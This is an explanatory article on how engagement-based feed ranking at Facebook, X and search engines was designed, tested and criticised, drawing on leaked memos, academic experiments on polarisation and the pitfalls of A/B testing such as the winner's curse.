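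score = points expected from the viewer + (chance that the viewer reshares × points expected from people who see the reshare)

For example, a cousin's news might be worth 2 expected points from the viewer, with no chance of a reshare. A rumour might be worth only 1 point from the same viewer, but have a 2% chance of a reshare that would earn 200 points from other people. The rumour then scores 1 + (0.02 × 200) = 5 and appears first, although the viewer is less likely to interact with it. (These numbers are invented.)

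The 2018 change gave an advantage to posts that spread through long chains of reshares, and Facebook's researchers had found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Researchers later concentrated on downstream MSI. In early tests, reducing it for civic and health information slowed the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

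A change that covers only civic and health posts depends on software to recognise them. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal Facebook note, warned that the civic classifier missed many such posts in countries at risk of violence. The team planned a month-long test in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. Three groups, together 3% of users, would each get a different change, and a control group of 1% would get none. One change removed downstream MSI for all content, another slowed posts that were moving quickly from person to person, and the third demoted posts at least two reshares from the original. None of them required software to judge what a post was about. The team would measure inflammatory content, misinformation, MSI and sessions.

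Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, had proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook remove downstream MSI more broadly. In an April 2020 memo to colleagues about the meeting, she wrote, "Mark doesn't think we could go broad." She said he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Hagey and Horwitz quote the memo, which is Stepanov's account of Zuckerberg's position, not his own statement. The quoted lines do not specify how large a loss would be "material".

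In effect, Facebook used MSI as a guardrail metric to judge a proposal to fix a fault in MSI ranking. Facebook had included the downstream term to increase interactions, so removing it would probably reduce them. That reduction would count against the proposal even if the lost interactions were mostly quarrels and false rumours. An independent guardrail, such as users' own ratings of their feeds, would not have had this bias.

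Facebook later accepted part of the argument. In August 2021 it said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits. This approach had drawbacks too. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes concerns that showing people less news would leave them less informed and more vulnerable to misinformation.

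### Facebook's replies

In *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, Zuckerberg rejected the accusation that Facebook put profit before safety. He said the company had introduced MSI knowing that people would spend less time on Facebook, because research suggested it was right for their well-being. He also argued that promoting anger for profit would be illogical because advertisers do not want their ads beside angry content. The August 2018 tests support his claim that MSI reduced time spent on Facebook. But in 2018 he had written that interaction was more profitable than passive viewing, so the drop in time spent is weak evidence that Facebook sacrificed profit.

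In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff, made the same argument but admitted that because MSI favoured friends and family, people were more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. Research on polarisation can help assess whether Facebook divided whole societies, but the staff warnings were mostly about the posts that MSI encouraged publishers and political parties to write.

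In written answers to the US Senate in April 2021, Facebook (2021) said that its process did not depend on any single goal or metric. It also said it would not consider a team successful if the team's changes increased problematic content along with engagement. But Stepanov's memo suggests that a single metric could block a change, at least when Zuckerberg considered the loss too large.

### Later changes to the weights

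Facebook revised the points several times, and the angry reaction is the best-documented case. Facebook had added five reactions beside the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. The Washington Post report *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) explains that from 2017 each counted as much as five likes. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the headline for implying that Facebook had singled out anger, when love had the same weight.

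Angry reactions were comparatively rare, at 429 million a week according to a 2020 document, against 11 billion love reactions and 63 billion likes. At five points each, they would have been worth about 2 billion points a week, compared with 55 billion for love. But Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content, so the weight could matter a great deal for those posts even though it mattered little for the average one.

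In July 2019 employees began circulating a proposal to reduce the weights of several reactions, in some cases to zero. At the last minute, Facebook dropped a plan to do so worldwide, and a staff member later wrote that the company had chosen caution "by not trying to distinguish different reaction types". In 2020 the company cut all the reactions to 1.5 points. That September it reduced the angry reaction to zero and raised love and sad to 2. Employees had considered public defensibility as well as evidence, asking the communications staff in a July 2020 document that Metz quotes whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable" for anger.

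The same round of changes removed points for single-character comments. Merrill and Oremus report that a comment containing only a full stop had been worth 15 likes. Live video had a weight of up to 600, which Facebook capped at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. High weights also undermined the company's efforts to demote harmful posts. A typical post scored a few hundred, but a small number reached a billion, and halving such a score still left the post at the top of the feed.

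After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Facebook altered other weights at about the same time, so this change may not account for the whole improvement. Still, the company had waited more than a year after the July 2019 proposal to make a change that, by its own measurements, did not reduce activity.

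## What engagement ranking did to users and politics

Facebook employees concluded from the company's own data that its ranking rewarded quarrels and false rumours. Outsiders cannot check most of that data, but academic researchers have run audits and experiments on Facebook, X and other platforms. Critics often claim that engagement ranking shows people posts they do not want, makes them more hostile to political opponents, and harms their health. The evidence that it shows people unwanted posts is fairly good, at least for political posts on Twitter. The results on hostility are mixed and the effects small, and experiments on adults have found almost no lasting effect on well-being.

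### What Twitter showed and what users wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter, now X, from February 2023. The 806 American participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then went through both sets in random order and said what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

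The table gives the difference between the engagement-ranked tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the tweet expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average engagement-ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The political tweets the algorithm chose were also more hostile to the other side (by 0.24) and left readers feeling worse about it (by 0.17). These differences remained significant after a correction for the 26 outcomes tested.

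Twitter had found in its own A/B tests that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. Launch reviewers who looked at time spent would therefore have favoured engagement ranking, even though users wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline of the ten tweets that each participant most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. But hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past some.

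X's algorithm still seems to promote posts that provoke anger, according to research on the feeds of 715 American users described in 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026). The research found that replies in particular make such posts more visible. The effect was stronger for Democrats.

These findings don't mean that most people who use ranked feeds would rather do without them. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users of social media prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%.

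### Experiments on political hostility

Political scientists call dislike of the opposing party and its supporters affective polarisation. They often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate how warmly they feel towards each side from 0 to 100 degrees. The table lists the main experiments that changed people's feeds and then measured this dislike. All were run in the United States.

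| Change to the feed | Platform and year | Users | Length | Effect on hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From ranked to chronological | Facebook, 2020 | About 23,000 | 3 months | Not significant |
| From chronological to ranked | X, 2023 | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Not significant |
| Fewer hostile political posts | X, 2024 | 727 | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer to opponents |
| More hostile political posts | X, 2024 | 529 | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder to opponents |
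| Five rankings meant to improve the feed | Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Gap between own side and opponents 1.5 degrees smaller |

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 presidential election. People given a chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and liked and commented less than those who kept the algorithmic feed. The two groups did not differ significantly in polarisation, political knowledge or turnout.

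Iyer (2023) notes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that a chronological feed on Facebook cut uncivil content by almost half but increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. These changes may have offset each other. Two companion experiments made narrower changes. One removed reshared posts, and the other reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither had a significant effect on polarisation.

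Meta was closely involved in designing the research. Michael Wagner, the professor who monitored the collaboration, judged that the company's influence over the agenda had made the researchers less independent. He still considered the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

### The emergency measures of 2020

The control group in the 2020 experiment did not have Facebook's normal feed throughout. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranking during the study to limit misinformation about voter fraud. Using separate data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election on 3 November. This drop overlapped with roughly seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks.

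Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency changes had caused the whole 24% fall and been in force throughout the experiment, the ranked feed without them would have contained only about 22% less (1 − 0.591/0.76). This estimate is rough, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the changes covered only part of the period. The criticism therefore weakens the finding that ranking reduced misinformation, but does not reverse it.

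The original paper had acknowledged that another alternative to Facebook's ranking might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues objected that the control group's ranking had changed, which affects the validity of the comparison. Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer, two members of the original team, later joined the dispute. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argued that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures, which raises questions about the data and Meta's control over it.

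The control group may have seen a calmer feed than Facebook normally provided. If so, the experiment would understate any polarisation caused by normal ranking. That possibility makes the null result less informative, but it is not evidence that normal ranking made people more hostile.

### Later experiments on X and other feeds

Another possible explanation for the 2020 result is that turning an algorithm off does not undo its earlier effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switching the algorithm on and off by paying active X users to keep to a randomly chosen feed in the summer of 2023. Seven weeks of the algorithm moved the policy and current-events views of people who had been using the chronological feed 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. They were, for instance, 7.4 percentage points less likely to have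 a positive view of Ukraine's president. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and more posts by political activists. Users who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, and people generally kept following such accounts after it was turned off. Neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off significantly affected hostility between the parties. However, users who had already chosen a chronological feed may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not observe. The conservative shift may also reflect how X in particular ranks posts, which Gauthier and colleagues say depends partly on its owner's preferences.

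Changing the amount of hostile content did have an effect. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to reorder people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for political violence, and a post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group.

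The first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts and felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Stanford University (2025) compared this 2.1-degree difference with the change in the general population over about three years. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so the comparison makes the effect sound more durable than the evidence shows.

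The experiment also tested the effect of hostile posts, not of engagement ranking itself. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Milli and colleagues, however, found that Twitter's ranking selected more hostile tweets. Together, the two studies suggest that engagement ranking could increase hostility by showing people more hostile content. But the experiments that switched a platform's whole ranking on or off have not detected that increase.

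The largest recent experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested five alternatives to the platforms' rankings on desktop computers around the 2024 election. Two promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Of the other three, one added credible news, one replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties, and one favoured political posts likely to interest both sides.

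On average, the five rankings reduced an index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The largest reductions came from the ranking that added news (0.044) and the one that combined constructive posts with less outrage (0.042). Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. X could apparently have made its users slightly less polarised while increasing the time they spent on the platform. But participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. A company using satisfaction as its launch metric might therefore reject a ranking that reduces hostility.

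### Well-being

Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being from switching X's algorithm on or off, and Stray and colleagues found none from their alternative rankings. Piccardi and colleagues did measure a change in mood while people were using X. Showing fewer hostile posts lowered anger by about 5 points on a 100-point scale and sadness by about 4, and showing more raised both by similar amounts. These differences were no longer significant in the final survey, when participants looked back over the week.

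General questions about attitudes or well-being may miss some harms. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* points out that even large ranking changes rarely affect such broad measures, and that an internal Facebook study had the same difficulty. The article favours asking people about specific experiences, whose effects may build up over time.

An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If a ranking lowered the well-being of 1% of users by a full standard deviation and affected nobody else, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, too little for any of these experiments to detect. The participants were also adults, so the experiments provide little evidence about teenagers. The Los Angeles verdict against YouTube and Meta does not fill this gap, because the case also concerned features such as autoplay. The claim that engagement ranking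 itself damages health remains largely untested among the people most likely to be vulnerable.

### From individuals to a society

These experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left everyone else's alone. As a simplified model, suppose a person's hostility depends on two things:

hostility = *a* × (own feed) + *b* × (everyone's feeds)

Here "own feed" is 1 if the person has engagement ranking and 0 otherwise, and "everyone's feeds" is the share of all users who have it. That share is the same for the treatment and control groups, so *b* cancels out when researchers compare them, and the experiment measures only *a*. Abolishing engagement ranking for everyone would change hostility by *a* + *b*, so a small effect in the experiment is compatible with a large effect on society or with none.

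There are reasons to think *b* matters. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that people learn from ranking which kinds of posts spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to everyone. The Polish and Spanish parties that spoke to Facebook's researchers described this kind of pressure. Even users with chronological feeds would see the harsher posts that resulted. Stalinski's *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* provides experimental evidence for one step in this process. Hiding toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks made users' own posts less toxic. It also reduced the time they spent there and the advertisements they saw, which gives platforms a reason not to hide such posts.

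But *b* may be small for politics. Iyer reports that posts linking to political news made up only 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook around the 2020 election, and people also get political information from many other places.

The length of the experiments also matters. In the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham calculates that the 2020 ranking changes affected polarisation by less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a nationwide rise of 1.1. He concludes that the experiments were too small to test whether social media contributed substantially to that rise, though he sees other reasons to doubt that it did.

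Suppose three months of engagement ranking raises polarisation by 0.02 standard deviations. If the effect happens only once, it explains about 2% of the national rise. If the same amount accumulates every three months, it reaches 0.8 standard deviations after ten years, or almost three-quarters of the rise. A three-month experiment would give the same result in both cases.

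## What a short experiment cannot measure

Three months is already long for a platform's own tests, which usually last between three days and three months, according to Sigerson and colleagues. Adding users makes a short test more precise, but it does not help if the metric improves when the product gets worse, or if the effect has not happened yet. A test can also miss how content creators react to a change, serious harm to a few users, and the difference between what people do and what they would choose on reflection.

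### Worse search results, more revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Bing test in which a fault gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who didn't find what they wanted had to search again, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results had become less useful by comparison. Bing's share of all searches and its revenue per search were two of its executives' main goals, so the fault looked like a great success by those measures.

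To find a better launch metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a run of searches that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The design of a test fixes the number of users in each group, so that number cannot serve as a metric. Queries per session should ideally fall, since people want to find things quickly, but they also fall when people give up. Sessions per user should rise if people are satisfied enough to come back, and Bing made this measure a key part of the criterion it uses to judge tests.

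Suppose a user normally has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, and a fault changes this to 9.8 sessions with 2.3 queries each. Total queries rise from 20 to about 22.5, but sessions fall by 2%. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a book by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, Bing still counts revenue but weighs it against sessions per user and other measures of user experience.

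The new metric, sessions per user, can still mislead in a short test. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes a 47-day experiment in early 2011 that deliberately gave about half of its 2.2 million users an older, weaker ranking algorithm. Queries per session rose by over 2% on the first day. Sessions per user also rose for the first three days before falling, and the fall took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. A test of a few days could therefore have favoured the worse algorithm even on the better metric.

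Kohavi and colleagues found that running the test for longer hardly narrows the confidence interval for the percentage change in sessions per user. Over a month, the differences between users in their number of sessions grow faster than the average does, which roughly cancels the benefit of the extra data. To detect a smaller effect, a company needs to include more users in the test.

### Users who learn slowly

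People who see many poor advertisements gradually learn to ignore them, which researchers at Google call ads blindness. If Google shows more advertisements, clicks rise at once because there is more to click on, and the learning comes later. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why running an A/B test for longer does not isolate this learning. The immediate effect of the extra advertisements varies with the season and with other updates to the system, and this variation can be larger than the effect of learning.

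They solved the problem with two additional comparisons. After the treatment period, they showed both groups the same advertisements, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from users' earlier experience. This meant waiting months for the answer, so they also drew a fresh random set of browsers each day and gave it the new version for that day only. These browsers and the long-term treatment group saw the same version, but only users in the long-term group had had time to learn from it.

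Users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. If *L* is the eventual change and *h* is the number of days in which half of it happens, then

learned change after *t* days = *L* × (1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*))

Suppose extra advertisements raise clicks by 5% at once, but eventually make users 8% less likely to click, with a half-life of 30 days. After a week, users have become only 1.2% less likely to click, and total clicks are still up by 3.7%. After three months clicks are down by about 2%, and in the end by 3.4%. (These percentages are invented, but the experts whom Sigerson and colleagues assembled also gave a half-life of around one month for the effect of ranking changes on daily users of social media.)

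*Focus on the Long-Term* reports that the learning depended on the quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked, including the pages they led to. In 2011 Google changed the auction that selects advertisements to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut advertisements on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. Their studies usually lasted about three months, which may still be too short. In an experiment at the music service Pandora, the effects of advertising after a year could be more than double those at two months.

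Facebook found a similar delay when it tested sending people only a few, highly relevant notifications. Visits fell at first. The data scientists suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more, so they kept the test running for a year. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes their account, reports that visits gradually recovered and ended above those of the control group. The quoted account doesn't give the size of the drop or the gain. *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that Meta has since reduced notifications on Instagram too, and that engagement rates rose. However, a rate can rise simply because a company stops sending the notifications that people ignore.

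Most changes do not reverse in this way. Netflix compared results at two weeks and two months in 200 tests, and the launch decision would have been the same in 95% of them. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that reversals are rare, but more common for certain changes, including changes to signals of content quality. For example, Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. The terms that mattered most were those against clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements. After one month, these users were more active than others and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. Evidence on reversals is selective, because companies tend to stop tests early when the results look very bad.

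A launch reviewer can't easily tell when a loss deserves more time. Kohavi and colleagues warn that teams often see an early upward trend and conclude that users are getting used to a feature. They show a convincing trend of this kind from a test in which both groups received the same version. They recommend abandoning a change that is still significantly negative after a couple of weeks. This advice is sensible for most changes, but following it could have ended Facebook's notification test and YouTube's policy against tabloid videos, which was still reducing watch time after three weeks.

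### Surrogate outcomes

When a company cannot run a test for a year, it can use a surrogate outcome, a short-term measure that predicts the long-term result. It may combine several metrics:

predicted change in daily users = *b*₁ × (change in clicks) + *b*₂ × (change in return visits) + …

The simplest surrogate for a long-term metric is its short-term value, such as daily users after one week in place of daily users after six months. Sigerson and colleagues found that more elaborate surrogates often do no better. Launch reviewers also distrust a prediction if nobody can explain why it changed.

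The main difficulty is estimating the weights *b*₁ and *b*₂. In a platform's ordinary records, people who click more this month are more likely to be active next year, partly because they have more free time, and making them click more would not change that. Pandora's researchers compared predictions from such records with the results of a 21-month experiment, and some predictions had the wrong sign. Past experiments are a better basis for the weights, but a company needs at least as many long experiments as there are metrics in the formula, and few companies have enough.

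A surrogate can also stop working once teams use it to decide launches. Suppose users who return on day 7 are usually still active on day 60. A team could raise the day-7 return rate by sending everyone a notification that day, without making anyone more likely to stay. A surrogate that predicts well for ranking changes may also fail for notifications. Companies therefore still need some long tests to check their surrogates.

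### Producers who adapt after launch

Long tests do not capture every delayed effect. They can miss spillovers, which are effects on people outside the group that received the change. On social media, these often pass through the people who make the content. Suppose a platform tests a ranking change on 1% of its users, and the change gives provocative posts 20% more reach. A publisher whose followers are spread across both groups would see the total reach of such posts rise by only 0.2%, and would have no reason to change what it posts. After launch, their reach would rise by the full 20%, which would give the publisher a reason to post more of them. The Polish party described this kind of reaction when it told Facebook that its own posts had become mostly negative.

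Even if some publishers reacted during a test, their new posts would reach both groups, so the effect would largely cancel out of the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues note that experiments keeping some users on chronological feeds for months or years measured the effects on viewers, but not on producers or the viewers' friends. Hohnhold and colleagues likewise say that Google's tests could not measure how advertisers and publishers responded.

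Spillovers can also happen through the ranking system, because it learns from the clicks of both groups. If the treatment group discovers a good product, the system may start recommending it to the control group. *Measuring service level learning effects in search via query randomized experiments* (2023), a paper from Amazon, proposes assigning versions by search query instead of by user. Everyone who searches for "kettle" might get the new version, while everyone who searches for "toaster" gets the old one.

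To measure how producers adapt, a company can assign whole clusters of people, such as regions, to the same version. A local newspaper would then find most of its readers on the new ranking and might change what it publishes. But people in the same region resemble one another, so each additional person provides less new information. If there are *m* people in each cluster and *ρ* measures their similarity from 0 to 1, then

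effective number of users = actual number / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

With 10 million users in 1,000 clusters and a similarity of only 0.01, the test is about as informative as an ordinary one with 99,000 users. With the earlier figures for daily use, the smallest gain it could reliably detect is about 0.7 minutes, more than ten times the gain in that example. Clusters also have to match producers' audiences. A national party would hardly notice a test in a few towns, but a company that assigns whole countries has very few clusters to compare.

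### Rare harm behind a good average

An average can even rise when a change seriously harms a few people. Suppose it benefits 999 users out of 1,000 by 1 unit each and costs the remaining user 200 units. The average effect is

(999 × 1 − 200) / 1,000 = 0.799

The launch metric rises by about 0.8 per person on average, but a launch to a million users leaves 1,000 people far worse off. A larger or longer test would only make the company more certain of that average.

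The Bing experiment with worse results shows that an average can understate the effect on the people most affected. Across all users, active days fell by only 0.3%, partly because many people never saw a seriously worse result. Song and colleagues then asked human assessors to identify queries whose top results had clearly deteriorated, and found roughly 450. Among about 5,000 treated users who had made such a query, daily sessions soon fell by about 5% compared with similar users in the control group, and by as much as 20% at the worst point. The researchers picked out these users afterwards, which makes this estimate less reliable than the overall one. Poor search results are a mild harm, but an average would understate a severe harm to a small group in the same way.

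A company can look for such cases with tail metrics, which count users with extreme outcomes instead of averaging over everyone. If a change raises the share of users who experience a recordable harm from 1% to 1.1%, a test needs about 163,000 users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, a number a large platform can easily reach. If a change doubles a harm that normally affects 1 user in 100,000, it would harm 10,000 more people on a platform with a billion users, and a test would need about 2.4 million users per group to have the same chance of detecting it.

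These calculations assume that the company records the harm. Harm may appear as a benefit in engagement data, for example when somebody in distress uses a product more, a problem that later arose with ChatGPT. Companies can survey users about specific experiences such as harassment, and Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes can measurably alter the answers. But the people worst affected may have stopped using the product before the survey reaches them. Short tests have a similar bias because they include too many highly active users and miss anyone who does not visit during the test. Checking many subgroups creates false alarms, as checking many metrics does.

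### Behaviour that people do not endorse

Even if a company could measure everyone's behaviour perfectly, it would still have to infer their interests from it. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this kind of problem to a party where a guest absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of crisps. The host concludes that the guest wants more and refills the bowl, although the guest would rather the host took it away.

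Kleinberg and colleagues' mathematical model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to visit the platform. It gains an average value of *v* from each item, but gives up *W*, the value of doing something else. After each item, it still wants to continue with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, the user can leave only when the impulsive self is not drawn to the next item. The impulsive self continues with probability *p*, which the researchers call the "moreishness" of the content.

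The reflective self therefore wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and the impulsive self adds another *p*/(1 − *p*), which bring no value and still cost *W* each:

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net value would be negative, the user stays away. The table applies the formulas to invented figures, with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

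| Version | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Still more moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

An A/B test that measures session length could not distinguish the second version from the third, since both lengthen sessions by 40%. If the company keeps making the content more moreish, sessions get longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, the version with the longest sessions gives the user no net benefit.

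The problem can also arise without moreishness, when content holds people's interest for longer but gives them less value per item. For example, a series of instructional videos might replace a short one that would have been enough. Goodrow's ten-minute bow tie video may be an example. But engagement is a good guide if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Some moreish content is also more enjoyable, so making a feed more moreish can benefit users up to a point.

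Long tests only partly solve this problem. In the table, a user keeps visiting while the net value falls from 10 to 1, so Bing's metric of sessions per user would not change until that user quit. In a real population, some people would quit sooner than others, giving an earlier warning. But real people often open an app out of habit, whereas in the model every visit is a considered decision.

Surveys can provide some of the missing information. A company could ask users how much they had wanted to watch and compare the answers with how much they watched. If they wanted to watch 10 items and watched 14, the four extra items imply that *p* is 0.8. The company could also check whether people are less satisfied after longer sessions, which would suggest that the content is too moreish. Minimising unwanted use alone would be a mistake, though, because a company could do that by driving users away.

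Companies get far fewer survey answers than clicks, so many of them, including YouTube, train models to predict the missing answers. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with the real answers, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Errors for individual users partly cancel out in the average of a large test. But several platforms found that the same model performed differently on different subjects, such as cats and politics, so a change that replaced one with the other could appear to alter satisfaction when it had only altered the prediction error.

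## How thousands of approved changes add up

A test of even one change can mislead a platform, and large platforms make many changes. Google launches thousands a year in its search engine alone. Drift is a large overall change in a system produced by many small changes that reviewers approved separately.

Drift is harder to find and undo than a single bad launch. If one launch lowers user satisfaction by 10%, the company can look for what it released just before the drop and reverse it. If 200 launches each lower satisfaction by 0.05%, no launch stands out, and reversing any one of them achieves almost nothing. This can happen even if every launch review followed the company's rules. Facebook adopted MSI in one large decision, so the immediate effects were not drift, but the smaller launches it later judged by MSI could have added some. Drift can also be beneficial, since recommendation systems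 improve mostly through small steps.

### Why summed gains overstate the total

A company that launches whatever did well in tests will tend to pick changes whose results were inflated by luck. The true benefit of these changes is smaller than the tests showed, which is known as the winner's curse.

Suppose the true effects of a team's changes follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation *τ*, and each test adds a random error with standard deviation *s*. If the test shows a gain of *d*, the probability that the true effect is *m* is proportional to

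exp(−*m*² / 2*τ*²) × exp(−(*d* − *m*)² / 2*s*²)

The first factor reflects how rare large true effects are, and the second how rare large test errors are. Their product is another bell curve, so its average lies at its peak, where *m*/*τ*² = (*d* − *m*)/*s*². Solving for *m* gives

expected true effect = *d* × *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²)

If true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1% and test noise is 0.2%, the fraction is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2. An observed gain of 0.5% then implies an expected true gain of 0.1%. The observed gain is statistically significant, at 2.5 standard errors, and the true effect has an 87% chance of being positive. Launching the change is reasonable, but recording it as a gain of 0.5% overstates its expected effect fivefold.

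The mistake grows when a company adds up the measured gains from its launches. If the team runs 1,000 such tests and launches every change with a significant gain, it will launch about 40. The test results for those launches will add up to about 19%, but their true effects will total less than 4%. About one launch in seven will lower the metric.

The formula assumes that very large true effects are as rare as a bell curve implies. In *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2019) checked this assumption against 1,026 real experiments by one product team. They randomly split each experiment's users in two and treated the second half as a repeat of the first. In the 168 experiments with fairly strong results in the first half (a p-value below 0.1), the second half generally showed smaller effects. The shrinkage was greater in smaller experiments, but the largest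 effects hardly shrank. The small gains that make up most of a mature platform's launches therefore need a much larger discount than the rare very large ones.

In *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, Kessler (2024) applied a correction of this kind to Amazon's A/B tests from 2023, using an undisclosed engagement metric. The corrected total was nearly 60% smaller than the sum of the test gains. One product group lost about 80% of its apparent contribution and another only about 42%, so a company that allocates staff and money by summed gains may reward the wrong teams. These figures depend on Kessler's assumptions about the spread of true effects, and he assumed for simplicity that all the tests followed the same launch rule.

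A holdout group provides a more direct check on the total. Minyong Lee and Milan Shen compared summed test gains with a holdout at Airbnb. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on choosing between several tested versions, summarises their work as showing that adding up only the significant results can inflate the total. Lee and Shen proposed a correction for this bias. Deng and colleagues point out that the correction applies to the total for a group of launches, and that a company cannot use it to work out how much to discount any one of them.

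### Choosing a launch rule from past tests

Running more tests does not remove the winner's curse, because the measured gain from each new launch includes its own random error. Only larger tests reduce it. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* explains that the winner's curse also makes it hard to choose a launch rule from past results. A rule that exploits noise will seem to have produced large gains when a company evaluates it on the same data that selected the winners.

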